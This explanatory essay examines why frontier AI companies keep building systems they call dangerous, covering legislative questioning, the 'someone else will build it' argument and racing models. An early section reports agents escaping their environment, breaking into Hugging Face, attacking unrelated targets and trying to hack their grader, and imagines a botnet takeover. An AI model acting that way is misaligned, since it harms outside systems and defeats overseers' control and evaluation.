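# Why AI companies build systems they call dangerous, and how their leaders answer politicians about the risk

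## The companies, the risks they describe and the ways politicians question them

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the leaders of several of them have said publicly that such systems could cause a catastrophe. These leaders continue to build the systems and give reasons for doing so. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators in the United States, Britain and other countries have asked them to explain themselves in public hearings, letters and private meetings.

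A company that trains the most capable models is called a *frontier developer*. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which was founded in 2015, and Greg Brockman is its president. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, runs it. Its models are called Claude. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google, which owns Google DeepMind. DeepMind's best-known founder is Demis Hassabis. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, and Elon Musk heads SpaceX, which has its own AI division. Jensen Huang often appears beside them, although his company, Nvidia, mainly sells the chips the others use to train their models.

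Most of these people signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signatories as Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei, Huang and, for OpenAI, Brockman. They recommended that developers track what their models can do in sensitive fields such as biology, put a dedicated team in charge of safety controls, appoint an outside auditor to verify those controls, and form an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary, and the companies that signed it had already adopted several of the practices.

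### The catastrophe they describe

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, up to human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists the dangers of losing control of AI systems and of people misusing them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He also lists serious economic disruption, which is a harm on a different scale.

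*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worry arises because developers train a model on large amounts of data and practice tasks and then test how it behaves, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. *Alignment* is the work of getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

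In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped the environment OpenAI had set up for them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a large cyberattack and a loss of control could happen as a single event, in which a more capable swarm that is no better aligned takes over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

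In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes at length, Amodei explained how AI could help someone engineer a pandemic. Biology worries him most because an attack could do enormous damage and is hard to defend against. Unskilled people who want to kill many others have so far lacked the means, which a capable AI system could supply. He argues that even if very few people intend to kill on that scale, a large attack is a real danger across millions of people and several years, though he does not expect one as soon as it becomes possible. He thinks the casualties could run into the millions.

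The leaders' most serious warnings are about systems more capable than today's. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at practically all intellectual work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) defines a similar idea, "powerful AI", as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One route to such systems is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that present models write a significant proportion of the company's code but cannot yet design their successors autonomously. Amodei believes recursive self-improvement has begun and that, without checks, it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control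 the results.

Altman made a similar statement on 30 November 2026: "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (reproduced in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In the accompanying OpenAI blog post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

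None of these leaders treats disaster as certain. Altman told Axios (2026) that things had "gone quite well so far", and he wants OpenAI to avoid both blind optimism and "doomerism". Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a risk of over 10% that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming ten years. The two Anthropic views can be reconciled, because Amodei is describing what happens if people choose well, while Hubinger is estimating what will happen given how people are likely to choose. A legislator who asks only how big the risk is may get either answer, depending on which of these the speaker has in mind.

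### Where politicians ask

Politicians question company leaders most visibly in congressional hearings. At a legislative hearing, a committee gathers views on a bill or on a subject that may need one. An investigative hearing examines what a person or company did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), most Senate committees rarely require witnesses to swear an oath at legislative hearings, although any senator may administer one. Sworn testimony is more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) describes much the same practice in the House, where a few committees traditionally swear in every witness.

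Witnesses generally submit a written statement at least a day ahead, summarise it aloud and then take questions. House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes with each witness. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, but some of its committees set the same limit until every member present has had a turn. The witness's answer counts against the five minutes, so a long reply about the benefits of AI leaves less time for questions about the dangers. The next questioner usually comes from the other party and may well change the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service, House members sometimes extend a colleague's time by unanimous consent, and a House committee may vote to let some members question a witness for longer.

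An unsworn witness can still commit a crime by lying. Under section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a federal matter faces up to five years in prison. "Material" means capable of influencing the body that hears it. Perjury, which does require an oath, carries the same maximum. Section 1001 applies more narrowly to Congress than to government agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) lists congressional hearings among the matters the section covers, but the section's text limits it to administrative business and to "investigations and reviews" under the authority of a committee or another office of Congress. A committee's formal inquiry clearly qualifies, but it is less certain that a general discussion of AI policy does.

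Both offences also leave considerable room for misleading answers. In the leading case, *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer cannot be perjury, even if the witness means to deceive. Concealment is a separate offence under section 1001, but the Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors must show the witness had a legal duty to disclose.

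Bronston's reply was an *equivocation*, which is a response, true or false, that does not give the information the questioner asked for. Legislators have little legal recourse against equivocation. Questions about catastrophic risk add another difficulty because they usually require a forecast, and to prosecute a witness for a false forecast, the government would have to prove that the witness did not believe it.

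After a hearing, members may send the witness *questions for the record*, which the witness answers in writing, normally not under oath. Section 1001 applies to false written answers just as it does to spoken ones. Without the hearing's time limit, a member can ask for a date, a number or a document that the witness could plausibly not have had at the hearing. The committee may print the reply with the rest of the record. But lawyers and communications staff can draft the answer, and a member who finds it evasive has to write again and wait.

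Legislators can also write to a company at any time, without holding a hearing. Their letters often set a deadline, but only a subpoena can compel a reply. Replies are not given under oath. A knowingly false reply could be a crime under section 1001 if the letter is part of a committee's investigation, but the section's wording suggests that it would not be if a senator wrote on his or her own account. The senator can send another letter or try to persuade a committee to call the executive in.

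Closed briefings are the hardest setting for outsiders to assess. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senate committees must keep a transcript or recording even of a closed meeting, unless a majority votes otherwise, but they only have to post the records of public meetings online. The rule does not cover informal briefings for a few members or their staff, because these are not committee meetings. Speakers at such briefings are not under oath, and here too, whether a lie would be punishable depends on whether the conversation was part of a committee's inquiry. Briefings are better than hearings for technical detail because questioning can last as long as both sides are willing, but the public cannot compare what an executive said there with what they said on television.

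Parliamentary committees outside the United States work differently. In Britain, a House of Commons select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of government and chooses its own inquiries. *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, in the Solicitors Journal, points out that company executives now appear before these committees as a routine part of doing business in the country. MPs have no fixed five-minute limit, and a member can usually stay with a point until it is clear. The chair shares out the topics, and the committee can write to the witness afterwards.

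Any Commons committee may administer an oath, and a witness who then wilfully gives false evidence faces the penalties of perjury. The provision, *Examination of witnesses on oath by the House of Commons* (1991), goes back to an Act of 1871. Committees seldom use the power, and an expert whom the New Statesman consulted knew of no record of any witness being punished for perjury before a committee since the Perjury Act of 1911. Lying to a committee when not under oath is a contempt of Parliament, and so, in theory, is evasion. The BBC's *How can select committees avoid being misled?* quotes Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, which includes witnesses who "prevaricate" among those whom a committee may report to the House. This covers more conduct than American perjury law does, but the most recent precedent in the guide dates from 1946–47. Sir Malcolm Jack, a former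 Clerk of the House, told a UK Parliament committee that the prospect of contempt and a formal admonishment "is not something that frightens people any longer".

Committees can still embarrass a witness. One chair closed a session on a company's supply chains by telling the witness that MPs were "pretty horrified by the lack of evidence". Embarrassment can do real harm to a company that depends on public trust, and in practice it is also the main penalty for evasion in Washington.

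### Reasons, motives and three tests

A *stated reason* is the justification a company gives in public, as distinct from the motive it acts on. In its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI said it was building the technology first because it expected a much better world as a result. People at the company may believe that wholeheartedly and also want to be rich, famous or first.

Suppose a roofer who needs work tells a homeowner that the roof will leak by winter. The roofer would say the same about any roof in the street, but these timbers are rotten and there is a good argument for replacing them. A neighbour with nothing to gain sincerely but wrongly says the roof is fine because it held last year. A homeowner who judged the two only by their motives would trust the neighbour, and the roof would leak.

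A company's motives still matter somewhat in judging its claims, because legislators often cannot inspect a model's safeguards or a company's internal test results and have to take some premises on trust. A strong financial interest is a good reason to ask for outside verification of them. Amodei himself called the money a "trap" in the essay that Axios covered, writing that the prize of trillions of dollars a year makes restraint very difficult for anyone.

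AI leaders use a few shared terms when they explain their reasons. *Replaceability* is the claim that if one developer abstained, another would build the same thing, so abstaining changes nothing. A *lead* is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. *Race to the top* is Anthropic's name for competition in which a careful company's safety practices spread to its rivals. *Pacing*, which Amodei and others began to call for in September 2026, means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.

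Each reason can then be tested in three separate ways. The first test is *soundness*, which requires true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Amodei, for instance, argues that AI is less dangerous overall because Anthropic exists. His argument is sound only if rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices and the benefit outweighs the extra speed that another strong competitor brings to the field. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so the argument depends on the size of each effect.

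*Consistency* means that the company acts as its stated reason implies. A developer that exists to spread good practice should publish its safety methods, and should sometimes give up revenue or part of its lead when caution requires it. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has done so many times. Inconsistency would not make the argument unsound, but it would be evidence that the company is acting for some other reason. Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, so conduct is often the best evidence available.

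*Candour* concerns whether a company tells legislators, investors, staff and the public the same thing. Some variation is harmless, such as an executive talking more about revenue to shareholders than to a Senate committee. Variation becomes a problem when a company tells one audience something but withholds it from another that needs to know. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of this in a post that Axios reported, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's president also signed the White House accord, which recommends outside audits. A company can, without contradiction, favour audits it arranges itself and oppose audits required by law, but it would fail the test of candour if it let legislators believe it supported both.

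## "If we do not build it, someone else will"

The simplest reason a company can give for building a dangerous technology is that refusing would achieve nothing. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI is coming, whichever company abstains.
2. One developer's abstention would not change when it comes or what form it takes.
3. So one developer's abstention would prevent no harm.

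The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive one day, it could arrive two years later, or with better safeguards, because one company dropped out. A company that accepts the conclusion also still needs a reason to build advanced AI, since the argument only removes one reason for staying out.

### Altman's email and Amodei's essay

Sam Altman made part of this argument in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in that case quotes it.

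Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has a fuller text of Altman's email, in which he asks whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff earn what people make at a successful start-up. He promised that the project would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

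In his email, Altman asserts premise 1 but contradicts premise 2. He wanted a new laboratory because he thought it mattered a great deal who built the technology first.

Amodei went further in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued mainly that the recipe is simple, because powerful AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computing power. He thought it had probably become inevitable when humans invented the transistor, and perhaps even earlier, when they learned to control fire. He added that if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies did so, authoritarian countries would carry on.

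Other leaders have reasoned the same way. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been "dragging my feet" on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as an example of this excuse. Anthropic says in its account of itself, which Lawfare quotes, that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", careful companies had better be among those building it.

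Eight months after his January essay, Amodei wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. The two essays don't flatly contradict each other, since he allowed for a "slight moderation" of speed in the first and still expects progress to seem fast in the second. But asking companies to slow down assumes that their choices partly determine when the technology arrives, which weakens premise 2.

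### Was it coming anyway?

The number of groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a human in all areas) is some evidence that its development is inevitable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. But the survey counted programmes with that aim, and most of them have never come near the frontier. It strongly suggests that somebody would have kept trying, but does little to show that they would have succeeded on the same schedule.

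Amodei's point about the recipe has a similar limit, because a simple recipe can still require expensive ingredients, such as computer chips. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian MPs that company leaders are wrong to think nobody can defuse the race. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he named chips as the place to intervene, because the race would not continue at anything like its present pace if no company anywhere could get huge quantities of them and the energy to run them. Developers would still find ways to do more with the chips they had, so such controls would probably slow progress rather than end it, but that is enough to dispute the claim that a substantial slowdown is untenable.

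Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed the manifestos of technology executives, makes a more general objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies develop in the direction of the money and regulation changes where the money is.

Krueger and Karpf both describe what governments could do, so a chief executive can agree with them and still think that closing one company would be futile. But the executive cannot reasonably treat government inaction as fixed while employing lobbyists to influence it. In his January essay, Amodei responded to people who think AI will inevitably destroy humanity by writing that it is easy for "clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". The same warning applies to his own claim that no group of governments could ever agree to restrain such a valuable technology. The claim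 may be correct, but he supports it mainly by saying that he cannot see how anyone would persuade authoritarian states to stop.

### Did new companies speed it up?

Premise 2 is partly a historical claim, since several of today's developers exist because their founders worried about someone else building AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Musk tried to prevent the sale, then began hosting dinners to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safer. In April 2026 he told a jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026).

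OpenAI's founders saw themselves as entering a race that Google was winning. On the day they announced OpenAI in December 2015, Musk wrote to Altman and Brockman that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". The next year he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes that message and adds that DeepMind does not seem to have welcomed the new competitor.

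The founders planned some restraint. In an email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The founders hoped to change how the technology arrived, but they also set out to build it before the leading company did.

Anthropic's founding similarly added a developer to the field, since OpenAI carried on without the staff who had left. Amodei recalls that, well before then, he had faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. He writes in the September essay that Anthropic's founders believed that not building the technology would deny people its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Two of OpenAI's founders also left and started competitors. Musk later set up xAI, and Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence.

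Google's response to ChatGPT is the best-known case of one company hurrying another. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. Within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and in April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google very likely would not have taken these steps so soon if OpenAI had never existed.

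These histories cannot prove that the technology itself came sooner, because nobody can rerun the decade without OpenAI. Releasing a chatbot earlier is different from inventing a more capable model earlier, although a popular product also attracts the investment that pays for the next model. Many of the causes of progress were common to the whole field. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, in 2017, and anyone with enough chips could use it. The record is also incomplete and biased, since many of the founding emails are public only because Musk and OpenAI each released the ones that helped their case. New entrants probably brought forward the public race and the spending that came with it, but it is uncertain how much sooner the underlying capabilities arrived as a result.

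Even a modest change in timing can matter, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The *capability frontier* is the level of AI that a developer has reached, and the *safety range* is the highest level it can handle safely. Danger begins when the frontier passes the range. Safety researchers use each generation of AI to help with their work, so if developers replace each generation twice as quickly, the researchers have half as long to learn from it. Developers then reach each later level of capability with less progress on safety. On this model, a faster race can increase the danger even if the same systems would eventually have been built anyway.

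### Weapons scientists and bean thieves

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. The standard treatment is Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same thing. Most people would not accept this excuse from them, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results.

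Glover separates this excuse from a similar one, that a single person's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose 100 armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. Some of them have qualms, so the next week all 100 return and each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm builds up by degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total, even if that fraction is too small to notice. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*. The principle counts against any AI company that says its contribution to the speed of the field is negligible.

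The weapons laboratory is a harder case because it has one vacancy. If the scientist refuses the job, someone else takes it and the amount of weapons research stays about the same. Something similar happened in business when campaigners pressed the Canadian company Talisman to leave Sudan's oil industry. An Indian state company bought its stake, and production continued.

This argument only partly fits frontier AI. There is no fixed number of companies that can build it, so a new developer adds to the existing ones rather than taking a place that would have gone to somebody worse. But if Anthropic or OpenAI closed tomorrow, its engineers would look for other jobs, and its chips and customers would go to its rivals. Rivals would therefore replace much of what the company did but not all of it, and the strict form of the argument requires complete replacement.

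Glover's main reply to the scientist is that the choice has other effects. A scientist who refuses can do something more useful. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and the scientist can then campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job while believing that nobody should do it may also start acting in bad faith elsewhere in life. Glover concedes that these effects will not always be enough, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the post. A refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell would have far more influence, and the same is true of the heads of the main AI companies. If one of them closed a leading company and told legislators why, it would be front-page news around the world.

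Glover calls one kind of side effect a *spiral*, and it fits the history of AI especially well. When people see a currency losing buyers, fewer of them buy it, which drives more buyers away. A small party that gains votes looks more electable and so gains more. Similarly, a company that enters the AI race because others are racing gives the next company another reason to enter. Altman cited Google in 2015, and founders since then have been able to cite OpenAI.

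Glover rejects two popular replies. The first is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he answers that the question has to include the relevant circumstances. Asking what would happen if every scientist took such a job *when an equally good replacement was waiting* gives the original answer again.

The other reply concerns complicity. Glover names it after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that an honest person should take no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover worries that people who think this way protect their own integrity at other people's expense. In an example he discusses from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. If the visitor refuses for the sake of his integrity, he lets nineteen people die whom he could have saved.

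The example fits the replaceability argument poorly. The visitor can save nineteen lives by taking part, but a company that claims only that it makes no difference saves nobody by taking part. Even a slight preference for keeping out of a harmful business would then be enough reason to refuse. To argue that taking part would save lives, the company has to make the separate claim that it would build the technology better than its replacement would.

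People who care about shared responsibility may think Glover concedes too much. He says it is unfair to stop helping push a car, because the others must push harder, but a voter whose party will win anyway burdens nobody by staying at home. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching guide to the paper, replies that people who object to unfairness think it wrong even when it burdens nobody. By the same reasoning, companies that jointly create a danger may share the blame for it even if no single company could have reduced the danger by leaving.

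A middle position is that people may sometimes do objectionable work because someone worse would otherwise do it, but that this excuse comes with duties. Anyone who uses it should admit that the work is objectionable, press for rules that would stop everyone from doing it, and compensate the people it harms. A company that tells the public "someone else will" and then opposes rules that would bind other developers does not meet these conditions.

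The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which a group causes a bad result although no individual's act seems to make a difference, whatever the others do. In practice, people rarely know that their act will make no difference. At most, they know that it probably won't. If leaving the field gave an AI company even a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, leaving would save 800,000 lives on average. Leaving could also raise the risk if a more reckless company took over. The company has to estimate both chances, and it cannot treat them as zero just because they are small.

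### The race to the precipice

Whether one more competitor makes a disaster likelier is a question that mathematics can clarify. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The race works as follows:

- Chance gives each team a *capability*, *c*, anywhere between zero and a maximum, μ (the Greek letter mu).
- Each team chooses a level of *safety*, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
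- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

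The maximum, μ, shows how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by being less careful about safety.

In the simplest version no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same level of safety and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is that the team was already going to win one time in *n*, and in those cases it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams go on cutting safety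 until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

*s* = μ/(*en*).

No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

When μ = 1 and two teams detest each other (*e* = 1), each takes half of the full precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If a third team joins, the benefit of skipping a precaution stays the same, but each team expects to win only one race in three, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Each team then takes only a third of the full precautions, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. Halving the hostility (*e* = 0.5) lowers the risk to 33% with three teams and to zero with two.

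Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everybody's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
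| 3 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own strength or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions.

An extra team can also lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.6%. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

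The replaceability argument depends on whether another team takes the place of one that leaves. In the simplest version of the model, the risk falls from 67% to 50% if one of three bitter rivals withdraws and is not replaced, but stays at 67% if a similar team steps in. The model cannot show which would happen, because it takes the number of teams as given.

The result also depends on several other assumptions. In the model, there is one race with one winner, and precautions always slow a team down. If customers preferred safer products, or regulators punished careless companies, a team could lose ground by skimping on safety. The teams all have the same preferences and the same enmity toward each other, so a newcomer cannot be more conscientious than the rest. Delay has no value in the model, although safety researchers could use the time. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing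 situations, but not as forecasts.

More recent models help to explain why companies might race even if they sincerely fear a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an extreme danger will not necessarily deter them, contrary to common intuition. Suppose a company would lose *D* in a catastrophe, which has the same probability, *p*, whether the company or its rival builds the AI. The expected loss, *pD*, is then the same either way, so only the prize for winning affects the company's decision, however large *D* is.

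The cancellation depends on *p* being exactly the same in both cases. If the company's withdrawal would lower the probability by some small amount, *d*, then staying in the race adds an expected loss of *dD*, which may be enormous when *D* includes everybody's death. A company that counts only its own losses will put a much lower figure on *D* than the public would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two such firms, which lose only their future profits in a disaster. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its technology, and the danger grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. Under certain conditions, including one on how heavily the firms discount future profits, the model's only equilibrium for two firms whose technology starts level with safety research is to race at full speed for ever. The incentive to race remains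 even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

Firms in this position might truthfully say that neither could fix the problem alone, but not that nothing would fix it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three laboratories and compares an open race with a common rule that binds them all. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 5.8% under the rule. The 75% is an assumption the paper takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the danger at full speed is only 25%, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, the model can no longer reproduce the amount of racing it is meant to explain. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although the researchers were not asked to assume development at full speed.

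## "Careful developers must be at the front"

Anthropic builds AI that it considers dangerous mainly because it believes the danger depends on who builds it and how, and that the world is therefore safer with a careful company among the leaders.

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company exists largely because safety researchers need to work on frontier models. That takes an organisation that can train large models and also puts safety first. Anthropic gave four grounds for this:

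- Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and researchers can make little progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers are trying to make future models safe, so they need to know how models' behaviour and safety methods change as models grow.
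- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence of it.

Amodei later put more weight on Anthropic's influence over other companies. In his November 2026 essay, he expects a race to the top to work in several ways. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques a careful company publishes, and they may have to match its practices to recruit good staff. The careful company's published risk analyses also help outsiders oversee the industry.

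Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though a company further behind can still have some effect. He says a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe version.

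In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak found the argument unpersuasive because it left out incentives. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that a company claiming it will resist those incentives has to explain how. He also asked why rival laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei has since answered that question with his account of recruitment, and has acknowledged that commercial pressure is real. Whether Anthropic can resist that pressure has to be judged mostly by what the company does.

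### Does safety research need a frontier company?

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that safety research depends on capable models. He writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were incapable of significant deception, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

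He was explaining why a slowdown made little sense in 2023, but the comparison is awkward for Anthropic. If researchers could learn so little about alignment from the best models of the time, then Anthropic gained little safety knowledge from being at the frontier in its early years, while it was already adding to the competition. Anthropic could reply that it needed the staff, customers and chips it gathered in those years to be at the frontier now. That is plausible, but it means that the value of those early years depends on how the company uses its position today.

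Researchers can also study a model without working for a company that builds one. Amodei has proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun to do so. If this works, any developer that let researchers in could host some of the research that Anthropic said required a safety-minded developer.

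Outside evaluators still need the developer's permission to study a model. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government replied that the institute continued to work closely with the company. Evaluators also cannot decide to use a company's computing power for a long safety experiment or hold back a product. A developer can do both, and this is a stronger reason to have a careful one than its access to models alone.

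Safety research on frontier models has drawbacks. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took their unauthorised actions in the summer of 2026 while the companies were testing them for hacking ability. Safety techniques can also make AI more commercially attractive. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI used this technique to build ChatGPT. Anthropic defends it as real safety research but acknowledges that it also has economic value.

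### When one more developer lowers the risk

The argument can be written as a condition. Suppose that if a careful firm stays out, a rival will build the decisive AI system, with a probability *r*₁ of catastrophe. If the careful firm enters, there is a chance *w* that it builds the system in the rival's place, at a lower risk, *r*₂. Its entry also makes competition faster, which adds an amount *a* to the risk whoever wins. The total risk is then

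*wr*₂ + (1 − *w*)*r*₁ + *a*.

This is lower than *r*₁ only if

*w*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) > *a*.

Take some invented figures. If the careful firm has a 30% chance of building the decisive system and would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, its entry is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points. Entry makes the world safer if faster competition adds less than 3 points of risk, and more dangerous if it adds more. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result:

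| Assumptions | Benefit of entry | Extra risk from competition | Total risk, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.3, *r*₁ = 20%, *r*₂ = 10% | 3 points | 2 points | Falls to 19% |
| Competition is more dangerous | 3 points | 4 points | Rises to 21% |
| The careful firm cuts the risk only to 15% | 1.5 points | 2 points | Rises to 20.5% |
| The careful firm has only a 10% chance of winning | 1 point | 2 points | Rises to 21% |
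| Competition is more dangerous, but rivals copy the careful firm and cut their own risk to 15% | 6.5 points | 4 points | Falls to 17.5% |

The last row shows why the race to the top matters so much to Anthropic's case. A rival still builds the decisive system 70% of the time, so making rivals 5 points safer improves overall safety by 3.5 points. That is more than the improvement from the careful firm's own chance of winning.

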